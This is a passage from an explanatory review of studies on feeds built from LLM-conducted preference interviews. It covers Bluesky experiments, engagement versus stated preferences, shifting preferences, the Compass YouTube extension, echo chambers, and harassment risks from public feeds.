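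Creators seldom heard from their readers, because Bluesky has no direct way to send feedback through a feed. Creators could see how often people opened their feed, but they couldn't tell from a drop in that number which rule was at fault. Bluesky's own Discover feed has long been able to use detailed data on clicks and views. The company has started to share such data with outside developers, which one creator said made "real recommendation work" possible. Most creators, though, lack the technical skill to use it.

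Work on custom feeds is mostly unpaid. One developer, whose tool hosts thousands of feeds, said donations no longer covered its server costs. Feeds that call a language model for every post would cost even more to run. Most feeds also have a tiny audience, and the median feed has three likes. Near the end of the study, the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky was a personalised "For You" feed. Likes are a rough measure of use, but this suggests that many people who could choose a feed with explicit rules would still like one that is personalised for them automatically.

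A feed built from an interview has one reader, who knows immediately when a post is wrong and can say so, but her corrections pile up. Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the work of cleaning up stored rules that no longer match what the user wants. One of their participants expected to spoil the feed with quick reactions and then repair it every couple of days.

They suggest that systems record where each preference came from, how old it is and what effect it has had, flag contradictions, and let temporary preferences expire. The interviewer could ask whether a preference is temporary when it records it. The invented reader's ban on human biology should stay until she lifts it, but a request for more posts about next week's eclipse could expire after the eclipse.

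## Whether interviews produce better feeds: the Bluesky experiments

Popowski and colleagues tested twice whether people prefer a feed built from an interview to one built from their own description. The pilot, with 102 participants, was nearly a tie. The main study, with 400, favoured the interview, but part of the interview's advantage may not come from its questions.

### The main study

The participants were crowdworkers in the United States who regularly used X. They listed three to five kinds of feed they might enjoy, chose one, and described it in their own words. A random half then had the interview, while the other half described the feed again with written guidance that covered the same topics.

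The system built two feeds for each participant from the same pool of 10,000 to 20,000 Bluesky posts, one from the first description and one from the second specification. Participants saw the two feeds side by side in random order. They rated the top twenty posts in each on a 7-point scale, then said which feed they preferred and why.

| Second method | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
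|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Popowski and colleagues first tested whether each group's preferences leaned away from neutral, taking their strength into account. The interview group's preferences did (p = 0.004), but the other group's did not (p = 0.53). If the interview made no difference, a lean as strong as the interview group's would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. A direct comparison of the groups also favoured the interview, but less decisively (p = 0.028). In a random pair with one person from each group, the interviewed person would have the stronger preference for their second feed about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the methods did not differ.

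About the same share of people in both groups preferred their first feed, but the interview group had more people who preferred the second feed and fewer who were indifferent. Almost three in ten interviewed people still preferred the feed built from their own paragraph, so a service could build both and let the user choose.

The ratings of individual posts show the same pattern. Interviewed participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in their first feed, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of twenty posts, that means they liked roughly one more and disliked one fewer. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0017), while written guidance made no detectable difference (p = 0.49).

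Some gains were much larger than the average of one post in twenty. One participant was interested in habits, focus and productivity. Their interview feed had practical posts, such as a tip about the Pomodoro technique of working in short timed sessions, whereas their first feed had several "vague motivational statements".

Both feeds came from what participants said they wanted, not from their likes, past behaviour or the accounts they followed. Nobody compared either feed with the one they normally read. The experiment therefore shows that an interview can improve on a typed description, but it doesn't show whether an interview can produce a better feed than ranking by predicted engagement.

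### Why interviewed people gave lower ratings

Interviewed participants rated the posts in both of their feeds lower than the other group did. Everyone had written the first description before the random assignment, so the first feeds should have been about equally good in the two groups. The groups probably differed in how they judged the posts.

Popowski and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates the odds of a post getting a higher rating. If the interviewed group's first feed is set at 1, the model's estimates combine as follows:

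| Group | First feed | Second feed |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Written guidance | 1.36 | 1.45 |

Multiplying the odds by 1.28 would turn a 50% chance of liking a post into 56%.

The researchers suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted and so become more demanding. Two other explanations fit less well. Seeing a better feed beside a worse one may lower people's ratings of the worse feed, but it should not also lower their ratings of the better one. The interviewer's slow replies annoyed some participants, but the interviewed group reported less frustration overall than the other group.

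Ratings rose more from the first feed to the second among interviewed people. But people who had only written guidance rated their second feed slightly higher than interviewed people rated theirs, a difference small enough to be chance. Popowski and colleagues don't compare the two kinds of second feed directly because nobody rated both and the groups used the scale differently. Those are good reasons not to use the ratings to decide which feed was better. But random assignment allows a fair comparison of how much each group enjoyed its posts, and on that measure the interview had no advantage.

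The interview might make the hypothetical science reader start to find vague posts irritating. She might then enjoy a better feed no more than she would have enjoyed a worse one the day before the interview. This matters less if the irritation fades within a week and the better posts keep coming, but the experiment ended too soon to show whether the irritation fades.

### How demanding the interview was

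While the system was building the feeds, participants answered a standard workload questionnaire with scales from 0 to 20. The interview took longer than writing guidance, but the two groups reported about the same mental demand and effort. Participants who wrote guidance felt more time pressure (3.9 against 2.8) and more frustration (4.0 against 3.4), though these scores are all low. They also felt less successful (15.1 against 17.1). One of them had to think for some time before writing anything, whereas interviewed participants always had a question to answer.

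These answers don't show that ordinary users would finish an interview. The participants were paid for about 40 minutes of their time, whereas someone setting up a feed on a phone can close the app. Their reported feeling of success also isn't evidence that the interview worked, because they reported it before seeing either feed.

### The pilot study

The pilot had the same basic design, but participants saw the feeds one after the other and rated posts on a 5-point scale. The interview feed won by 40% to 38%, with 22% neutral. With written guidance, the second feed won by 31% to 25%, with 44% neutral. Neither result differed significantly from an even split.

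Participants nevertheless liked 67% of the interview's posts, compared with 60% for both the first descriptions and the written guidance. They disliked 13%, compared with 20% for the first descriptions and 18% for the guidance.

Participants also chose between twenty pairs of posts drawn from their two feeds. The interview feed's ranking agreed with 61% of these choices, compared with 51% for written guidance and 48% for the first descriptions. This is weaker evidence about ranking than it seems, because the 61% partly repeats the finding that people liked the interview feed's posts more. A post missing from a feed counted as ranked below any post in it, so when only one post of a pair appeared in the interview feed, that feed counted as agreeing whenever the person preferred its post.

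People can like the posts more on average without preferring the feed, because the average can rise even when some people get fewer posts they like. Suppose half of a group gets three more posts they like out of twenty, and the other half gets one fewer. The average rises by one post, but the group may split evenly on which feed is better. Something like this may have happened, because interviewed participants were more likely than the others to feel strongly in either direction. Ratings of single posts also don't measure repetition or the absence of something the person particularly wanted.

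After the pilot, Popowski and colleagues added the importance ratings, the graded bands and the rules against excessive detail. The interview's lead in overall preference then grew from 2 percentage points to 19, but the changes may not be the cause. Only about half of the pilot's 102 participants had the interview, so a difference of this size between the two studies could easily be chance. The studies also differed in their rating scales, feed layout and recruitment of participants. The interview's lead in liked posts stayed about the same, at 7 points in the pilot and 6 in the main study.

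### How interview feeds went wrong

Many people who preferred their first feed thought the interview feed was too uniform, and described the first as "broader" or "a bit more balanced". This is predictable when posts are scored separately. The more exactly a specification describes the ideal post, the more closely the top twenty posts resemble it, and therefore each other.

A detailed specification can also exclude posts the user would have been happy to read. Suppose 100 available posts are on the right subject, and the user adds three requirements, each of which half of the posts meet, independently of the others. Only 12 or 13 posts will meet all three. To fill a feed of twenty, the system has to add posts that miss at least one requirement, and it may choose them because they satisfy minor ones. In the main study, a few people got completely empty feeds, and others got what the researchers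 call "relatively inane content".

The pilot provides some evidence that the limited inventory was the problem. Eight participants complained of irrelevant posts in their interview feed. For four of them, the system had scored those posts markedly lower than the posts in the first feed, and for about two more it had scored them slightly lower. In these cases, the system seems to have run out of good matches and to have scored the remaining posts accordingly. The comparison is rough, because a score of 0.6 may indicate a better match under a strict specification than under a loose one.

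A service could use the same signal to decide when to suggest relaxing a requirement, for instance when the twentieth post scores only 0.3.

In other cases, the interview obscured what the user cared about most. The pilot participant whose interview turned towards high fashion had begun a three-sentence description by asking for positive posts, so a ranking model could hardly miss the request. In the longer specification, it was one of many. Another pilot participant cared most about personal announcements, such as weddings, and found that the interview feed gave them too little prominence.

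The main study included importance ratings, which the pilot lacked, but the *Star Wars* fan who took part in it still found fewer relevant posts in the interview feed. A three-level scale can mark *Star Wars* as essential, but it can't show that *Star Wars* matters more than everything else marked essential. It also can't fix a shortage of *Star Wars* posts.

Participants had approved the preferences that the interviews added, and Popowski and colleagues take this as evidence that the preferences were not simply false. They conclude that the main failure was in weighing preferences against each other. That may be right, but approving a plausible paragraph is easy, and some users may have agreed to things they didn't much care about.

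In the pilot, people whose first description was already specific about topics tended to prefer the feed made from it, which suggests that they are less likely to benefit from an interview, although the association was noisy. One such description asked for physics, cosmology and discoveries in AI, and named several comedians. An interviewer could ask these people fewer questions about topics but should still ask the other questions, because the fan of the Bills and the Mariners named exact teams and still benefited from being asked about tone.

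### Practice, recognition and time

The interview always came second, after participants had described their feed once. They knew from the start that they would make two versions, so some may have put little effort into the first. But the group with written guidance also had a second attempt and gained very little from it, so practice alone can't explain much of the interview's advantage.

That group is an imperfect control because many people in it barely changed their text, so they saw nearly the same posts twice. They had a second attempt but may not have given it much more thought. A stricter control would have people answer a fixed list of questions for as long as an interview lasts. It would also show whether the questions need to adapt to earlier answers, which neither experiment tested.

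Participants may also have recognised the feed they had worked on, because someone who has just insisted on factual updates about two teams will easily spot the feed that provides them. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that people might rate a feed more highly because they put more work into it.

Research on controls that do nothing suggests how large such an effect could be. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested this again with 762 people. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for a minute, some with a slider that filtered posts by popularity and others with a fake slider that showed a random selection. The largest estimated difference in satisfaction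 between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, whereas a fake slider had added about 1 point in the original study.

The newer result makes it less likely that belief alone produced the preference for interview feeds. But only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it, so the effect on those who did could be larger than the average. An interview also takes much more effort than a slider, and may create stronger expectations.

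*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows how such expectations can affect ratings. In the study, 162 people read a description of a language model that matched, overstated or understated its ability, then worked with the model. Their opinions of it changed depending on whether it met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The quality of what they produced with it did not predict the change. In the Bluesky study, interviewed participants felt more successful before they had seen any posts, which could similarly have made them more generous towards the feed they recognised.

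High expectations can also lead to disappointment. When Morabito and colleagues oversold a model, people thought less of it after using it. An interviewer that asks very precise questions may lead people to expect a very precise feed, which could help explain why some participants strongly disliked the result.

The pilot provides the best evidence against recognition as the main explanation. Its participants had also been interviewed and could presumably recognise the result, yet they split almost evenly. Participants in the main study also gave reasons about the posts, such as too much soccer or irrelevant weather alerts. Recognition may have added a few points to the 48%, but it probably didn't produce the whole lead. Mixing all forty posts together and collecting the ratings before showing either feed would make recognition harder.

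Both experiments measured satisfaction in a single session. Popowski and colleagues point out that specific preferences may change more readily than broad ones, so the interview's advantage might shrink over time. For example, the invented reader may be tired of fun facts about planets by next month, though she will probably still like science.

Users could correct the specification as their wishes change, but a small field study suggests that many won't. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, followed 15 people using YouTube Shorts, a short-video feed, in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight used a version that asked about their preferences while they watched, and together they refined those preferences 92 times. The other seven, who had to initiate any changes themselves, made one refinement in total, and one participant forgot that the system existed. The groups were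 very small and came from a university, but the difference is large. A feed built from one interview may need to prompt its user for corrections.

A longer comparison of interviews and typed descriptions should be practical on Bluesky, where the trial of Bonsai ran for more than a week.

### Asking questions or rewriting the answers

The interview in the main study collected more information about what people wanted and also sorted it into graded bands. Typed descriptions apparently went to the ranking model as written. If so, the study can't separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of rewriting the answers.

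The pilot came closer to separating the effect of the questions from the effect of the text's format. A language model rewrote each first description as a report of two or three paragraphs, unless it already was one, with instructions not to extrapolate. The interview also ended in a report of that length, so the ranking model worked from the same kind of text in both cases. Participants still liked 67% of the interview's posts and 60% of those from their first descriptions. This is the cleanest evidence that the questions themselves help. However, people clearly preferred the interview feed as a whole only in the main study, where the formats apparently differed.

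| | Specification in prose | Specification in graded bands |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | Both studies | Not tested |
| Interview | Pilot study | Main study |

Studies of other systems suggest that rewriting alone may not add much. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the guidelines that other models use to grade summaries, medical conversations and chat. A single rewrite produced no detectable change in how well the grades agreed with people's judgements. Han and Kim also cite earlier work in which adding examples to such guidelines tended to help and making them more complex tended to hurt; the graded bands add both examples and complexity.

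Barua and colleagues tested a system closer to a feed, which matches videos to a short preference such as "scientific fun facts". Matching got worse when a language model expanded the preference into a list of topics. AUROC, which measures how often a relevant item scores above an irrelevant one, fell from 0.904 to 0.842.

Neither result rules out a benefit from the bands. Han and Kim started with guidelines written for human annotators and told the model not to add new ideas. A participant's 29 words about unbiased news leave far more room for useful additions. Barua and colleagues tested a system that compared embeddings, so it couldn't follow an instruction to give one kind of post 0.8 and another 0.3.

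Researchers could fill the empty cell in the table by adding a feed with bands that a model writes from the first description alone. Comparing this feed with the one from the original text would show how much the rewriting adds, and comparing it with the interview feed would show how much the user's answers add. Each participant could rate all three feeds, which would mean sixty posts instead of forty.

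The model should be free to guess what the user left out, because a service that skipped the interview would let it. It could probably work out that someone who wants reliable news would like links to sources, but not that "my community" meant north-east Ohio. If most of the interview's advantage came from facts the model couldn't guess, a service might do nearly as well by asking two or three questions and guessing the rest.

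## When stated wishes conflict with later behaviour or other people's interests

A feed built from an interview follows what its user said on one occasion. Suppose a friend sends the invented science reader a video of heart surgery. She has excluded human biology from her feed, yet she watches the video to the end and looks for two more. She may have got over her squeamishness, or she may feel sick and be unable to look away. A recommender that ranks by engagement would now show her more surgery videos, which her specification would still exclude.

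When a user's later behaviour conflicts with what she told the interviewer, either could be a poor guide to what she wants. Her behaviour may come from an impulse she regrets. Her stated wishes may describe the person she would like to be, or a person she no longer is, and she may have forgotten stating them.

### Crisps and salad

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could refill it, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

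Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. The user sees posts one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- **v** is the average value of a post while the user still wants to read.
- **W** is the value of what the user could otherwise do in that time.
- **q** is the probability, after each post, that the user still wants more.
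- **p** is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive side, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. The paper calls this "moreishness".

On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W from each. After that, the posts are worth nothing and each one costs W, but the user sees another p/(1 − p) of them before managing to leave. This gives

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

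Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

A user who expects a negative benefit doesn't open the app. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the user always wants five posts, and the results depend on p:

| p | Posts seen | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A platform that raised p to lengthen sessions would stop at about 0.83, where the user gains nothing, because the user would quit if it went any further. The platform can't predict this from session lengths alone. A nine-post session is worth 1 to the user if p is 0.8, but it would be worth 9 if p were 0 and the user really wanted nine posts. A company that cared only about its users' happiness could therefore make the same mistake. However, some increase in p can leave users better off if the posts that hook them are also the more valuable ones.

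Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend. If someone wanted five posts and saw nine, the four extra posts give p/(1 − p) = 4, so p, the chance of reading another post after wanting to stop, is 0.8. A platform could also suggest a break and see how many people leave, since those who still want to read will carry on. The feed interview has no question about time, but one could be added.

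The model can't settle the dispute because it assumes the reflective side is right. It shows how engagement could mislead a platform but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### What Twitter users wanted more of

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured this conflict on real feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement ranking, using a browser extension, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants judged the tweets in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from, and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

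The table shows the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets usually vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
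| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants more such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed. Yet users said they wanted its tweets only very slightly more than the newest ones, and they wanted its political tweets less. The conflict between behaviour and stated wishes therefore seems concentrated in politics. For other subjects, engagement was a slightly better guide to what people wanted than recency. Recency is an easy baseline to beat, but the result doesn't suggest that platforms should ignore behaviour.

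These stated preferences were reactions to actual tweets, so they were probably less idealised than answers about an imagined feed. Participants may still have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy political fights. They were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study covered only one point in time.

### Ideal feeds for somebody else

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal news feed. The researchers counted a gap if a participant engaged with a low-quality post, such as one from a conspiracy site or a fiercely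 partisan page, but gave that kind of post one coin or none.

Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more. That result is partly built in, because the researchers excluded four people who showed no gap between the two. Before that exclusion, 34 of the 38 people who had passed the other checks showed a gap, but this is weaker evidence that the gap is common than it sounds, because participants had only ten coins to divide among eight posts. Someone who liked every kind of post equally would have to give at least six of them one coin or none, and could then show a "gap" by tapping a single partisan post. The instructions also asked people for instinct in one task and an ideal in the other, which would tend to make their answers differ.

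In interviews, the 20 participants designed a feed for one of three personas: a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative. They named the values the feed should serve, then ranked or discarded 15 posts. Afterwards they compared their feed with one that sorted the same posts by their engagement on Facebook.

Most participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random orderings did. They talked most about balance and accuracy, while only five mentioned entertainment. Four participants produced feeds closer to the engagement ranking. Two of them were deliberately thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted an educational feed but didn't get a high-quality one because they didn't know which news outlets were reliable.

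This design is good for finding out how people explain the gap and which values they trade off, but it can't show what they want for themselves. Kim and colleagues used personas to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, but choosing fact-checks for a stranger may be even easier than choosing them for oneself. Participants generally found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement feed, but they had just spent time making them, nobody had tailored the engagement feed to the persona, and no participant used either feed for a week.

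### Which version of a person to follow

One participant pointed out that people might feel liberal on some days and "other days something else". Both wishes may be considered and sincere, so the system has to decide whether to follow what the user wanted last month or what they want now.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that the obvious answers can all go wrong. In one example, a recommender can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now rates each exposure at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. Suppose the recommender exposes him five times:

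- **By his preferences at each moment**, the total is −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, so a system that maximises this total will convert him.
- **By his original preferences**, the total is 5 × −100 = −500, so the system will leave him alone.

Following the original preferences looks much better here. But if Bob is already a believer when the system first learns what he wants, the same rule will make it show him conspiracy theories indefinitely and discourage him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compared eight rules for combining a person's preferences over time. Each either permitted influence that people would object to or was so restrictive that the system could do nothing in many situations.

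A specification that nobody revisits works like the second rule. If the invented reader's wish to unwind came from one bad month, her feed will keep showing her relaxing posts after that month ends. The first rule's danger depends on how a company trains its system. The feed interview's ranking model has no incentive to change her tastes, because it scores posts against a text, not against what she will want next month. Training the interviewer to maximise her satisfaction over a year would create that incentive, because it could score well by steering her towards tastes that are easy to satisfy.

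Carroll and colleagues doubt that a simple solution exists, but they note that people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. Friends do this partly by paying attention to the kind of request, and Trattner proposes something similar for feeds. If a user pauses a topic for a month or removes it until further notice, the instruction should hold for that long, even if the user reads a related article. If the user only asks to see less of something, the feed can adapt to their behaviour, provided they know that it will. On this view, the surgery videos shouldn't lift the invented reader's exclusion, although the system could ask whether she still wants it.

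Following the latest explicit request is not always right either. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a woman with health problems tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. She foresaw this conflict and had already said how to handle it. An interviewer could get the same information by asking, for each essential exclusion, whether the recommender should ignore the behaviour, ask again, or follow the new interest if the user starts watching that material anyway.

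European law doesn't settle how long a platform must follow a user's instruction. Trattner explains that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them, and requires very large platforms to offer an option without profiling. Voluntary guidelines from 2025 recommend feedback with lasting effects, but only for protecting minors.

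### Asking while people scroll

Compass, the browser extension that Barua and colleagues tested on YouTube Shorts, keeps asking about preferences instead of relying on what people said at the start:

1. The user names a preference, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model writes a rubric for it, a list of up to five kinds of video that fit.
2. YouTube loads videos before the user reaches them, so Compass has time to examine each one. A model describes the video from its title, tags and three still images, and the system compares the description with the rubric.
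3. If the match is clear, Compass marks a wanted video with a small label or hides an unwanted one. If the match is uncertain, it asks. For example, it might ask whether a video about human culture counts as a fun fact. The answer becomes an example, and the model revises the rubric.
4. When the user likes or dislikes a video, Compass may suggest a new preference. It also summarises from time to time what the user has been watching.
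5. If fewer than 6% of the videos from the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, Compass searches for matching videos and plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's recommender treats this simulated engagement as the user's own and should start recommending similar videos.
6. If that takes too long, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed itself.

The fifth step reverses the usual order, since the stated wish now produces the behaviour that the platform learns from. It also has a drawback that the study didn't measure. Likes from a background tab could affect what YouTube recommends to other people, who can't tell that nobody watched the videos.

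The ten-day study compared this full system with a manual version that hid unwanted videos and simulated engagement once for each new "See More" preference, but left users to make any later changes themselves.

| Average per person | Full system | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Watched videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
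| Watched videos matching an "Avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Rounds of simulated engagement | 21.5 | 5.9 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for "Avoid" preferences. The constant simulation and the 107 inserted videos are a better explanation for the more than doubled share of wanted videos than the refinements from accumulated answers. The full system's feeds matched people's preferences well from the first session and didn't improve after that. The manual feeds gained about six percentage points a session but still finished behind.

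The measure may also have missed any benefit from the answers. The researchers used a model to match videos to preferences instead of asking people whether they had wanted each video. The model didn't use the examples that people had added, and at the setting used it found only about 59% of the videos that participants had labelled relevant. People rejected fewer of the system's prompts as the sessions went on, which hints that the answers helped.

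These results are tentative, as Barua and colleagues acknowledge, because the study had only 15 participants, mostly aged 18 to 24 and recruited through personal connections. Users of the full system felt more in control of their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The study shows that a tool can keep a feed close to what people have asked for, but it is much weaker evidence that they were glad of it afterwards.

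### One long interview or many small questions

Nobody has compared Compass with an interview directly, but each has fairly clear strengths. An interview happens before the user has anything to scroll through, so it is a good time to ask about purpose and limits. Small questions come with an example on the screen, which helps people who can't foresee what they will dislike, and they can also pick up changes that happen after the interview.

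Small questions also get narrow answers. Of the 92 refinements that Compass users made, 76 were labels on example videos and only 10 changed the wording of a preference. People mostly set preferences about topics and rarely mentioned variety, pace or compulsive use, although the system showed them summaries of their viewing. Someone who is asked about a guitar video will think about guitars, even if the problem is that they have been watching for two hours.

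Compass also interrupted its users often, showing eight people 506 prompts over 36 half-hour sessions, or about 14 per session. Users swiped past 72% of the prompts. They responded usefully 34% of the time when the system was uncertain about a match, but only 9% of the time when it was merely displaying a confident one. This supports asking only when the system is uncertain.

Combining an interview with small follow-up questions seems best. Goyal and colleagues found that people used quick reactions to steer while browsing and written rules for deliberate changes, and moved between the two over time. The interview could set the purpose and the firm exclusions, and the questions could then adjust the details. But a single tap shouldn't overturn something the user called essential. If the invented reader taps "more like this" on a surgery video at midnight, the system could wait until the next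 day to ask her about it.

### Avoiding the news

Giving users what they ask for can also affect other people. For example, users could exclude all news, but a democracy depends on enough people knowing what is going on. In the Compass study, 15 people wrote 154 preferences. Nine were about politics, guns or the military, and seven of those asked to avoid the subject. The sample is small, but it is not surprising that some people want to see less politics.

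Users who ask to see less of something may still want to be informed about it. The Twitter users disliked the political tweets that the engagement ranking chose, which were much angrier than the newest ones. Trattner gives the example of a reader who wants fewer disaster videos but still wants to follow a local newspaper. An interviewer can ask whether the user objects to the subject, the source or the style of coverage.

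The feed interview's designers imagine people keeping several feeds, perhaps one for news and another for winding down, so that no single feed has to offer a balanced mix. They also suggest that the system could propose informative or less hostile options. This seems reasonable if users can see and refuse these proposals, but it matters who chooses the options, as it does with the interviewer's other suggestions.

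### One-sided feeds

People might also ask for feeds that never challenge them, and the evidence on this is mixed. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than the engagement feeds, almost entirely because they had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up about the same share of political tweets as before.

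By contrast, the feeds in Kim and colleagues' study mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement feed did. One participant deliberately put Fox News next to CNN. The researchers conclude that following stated preferences doesn't necessarily create echo chambers.

That is true but doesn't show much about real feeds. The researchers chose the 15 posts to include both sides, so even the engagement feed was mixed. Participants also chose for a persona, and some personas were defined by their openness to different views. The Twitter users judged tweets from their own feeds, so their result is more relevant to what people would choose for themselves. It has a similar weakness in the other direction, because about half of the 20 tweets came from the engagement ranking and there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose.

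Both results could be right if people endorse balance in general but reject it when judging individual posts. An interviewer that asks users to describe a good news feed would then record a wish for both sides, while their answers to small questions during browsing would gradually remove one side from the feed. Nobody has tested this, but a system that combines the two methods should check for it, perhaps by showing users how the mix of views in their feed has changed since the interview.

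Milli and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard for ranking tied tweets. Ties were common because participants had answered only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, instead of at random, the feeds contained far less hostility and were no more one-sided than the engagement or chronological feeds. The feed interview's quality scores also produce many ties, so the same rule would be easy to add. The rule imposes a value that the user may not share, but it only affects the order of posts that the user's wishes rank equally.

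The effect one-sided feeds would have on people's politics is less certain. Milli and colleagues measured feelings immediately after each tweet. They note that ranking experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which lasted up to three months, found no significant effect on hostility between parties. Those experiments could not measure how a ranking changes what people post.

### Public feeds and harassment

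A private feed mostly affects its reader, but Bluesky also lets people publish feeds for others to follow. Outside software can read public posts as a continuous stream, so a feed can collect posts from people who never expected much of an audience. Someone could ask for posts by teenagers describing their mental health, publish the feed, and send hostile strangers to accounts with 30 followers. Harassers can already do this by reposting, but they have to find each target by hand, and a language model that reads every post makes the search much easier.

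The feed interview's designers propose warning Bluesky users that software can collect their public posts. They also propose a privacy setting that would keep an account's posts out of automated collection while still letting people view and follow the account normally. A warning puts the burden on potential victims, many of whom will never read it. The setting would protect people better, but it would also keep their posts out of harmless feeds, including the invented reader's. Checking feeds when someone tries to publish them would not affect private feeds and would put the burden on the person seeking an audience. The specification would help with that check because it states in plain language which posts the feed should select, although a harasser could describe the same targets in innocent terms.
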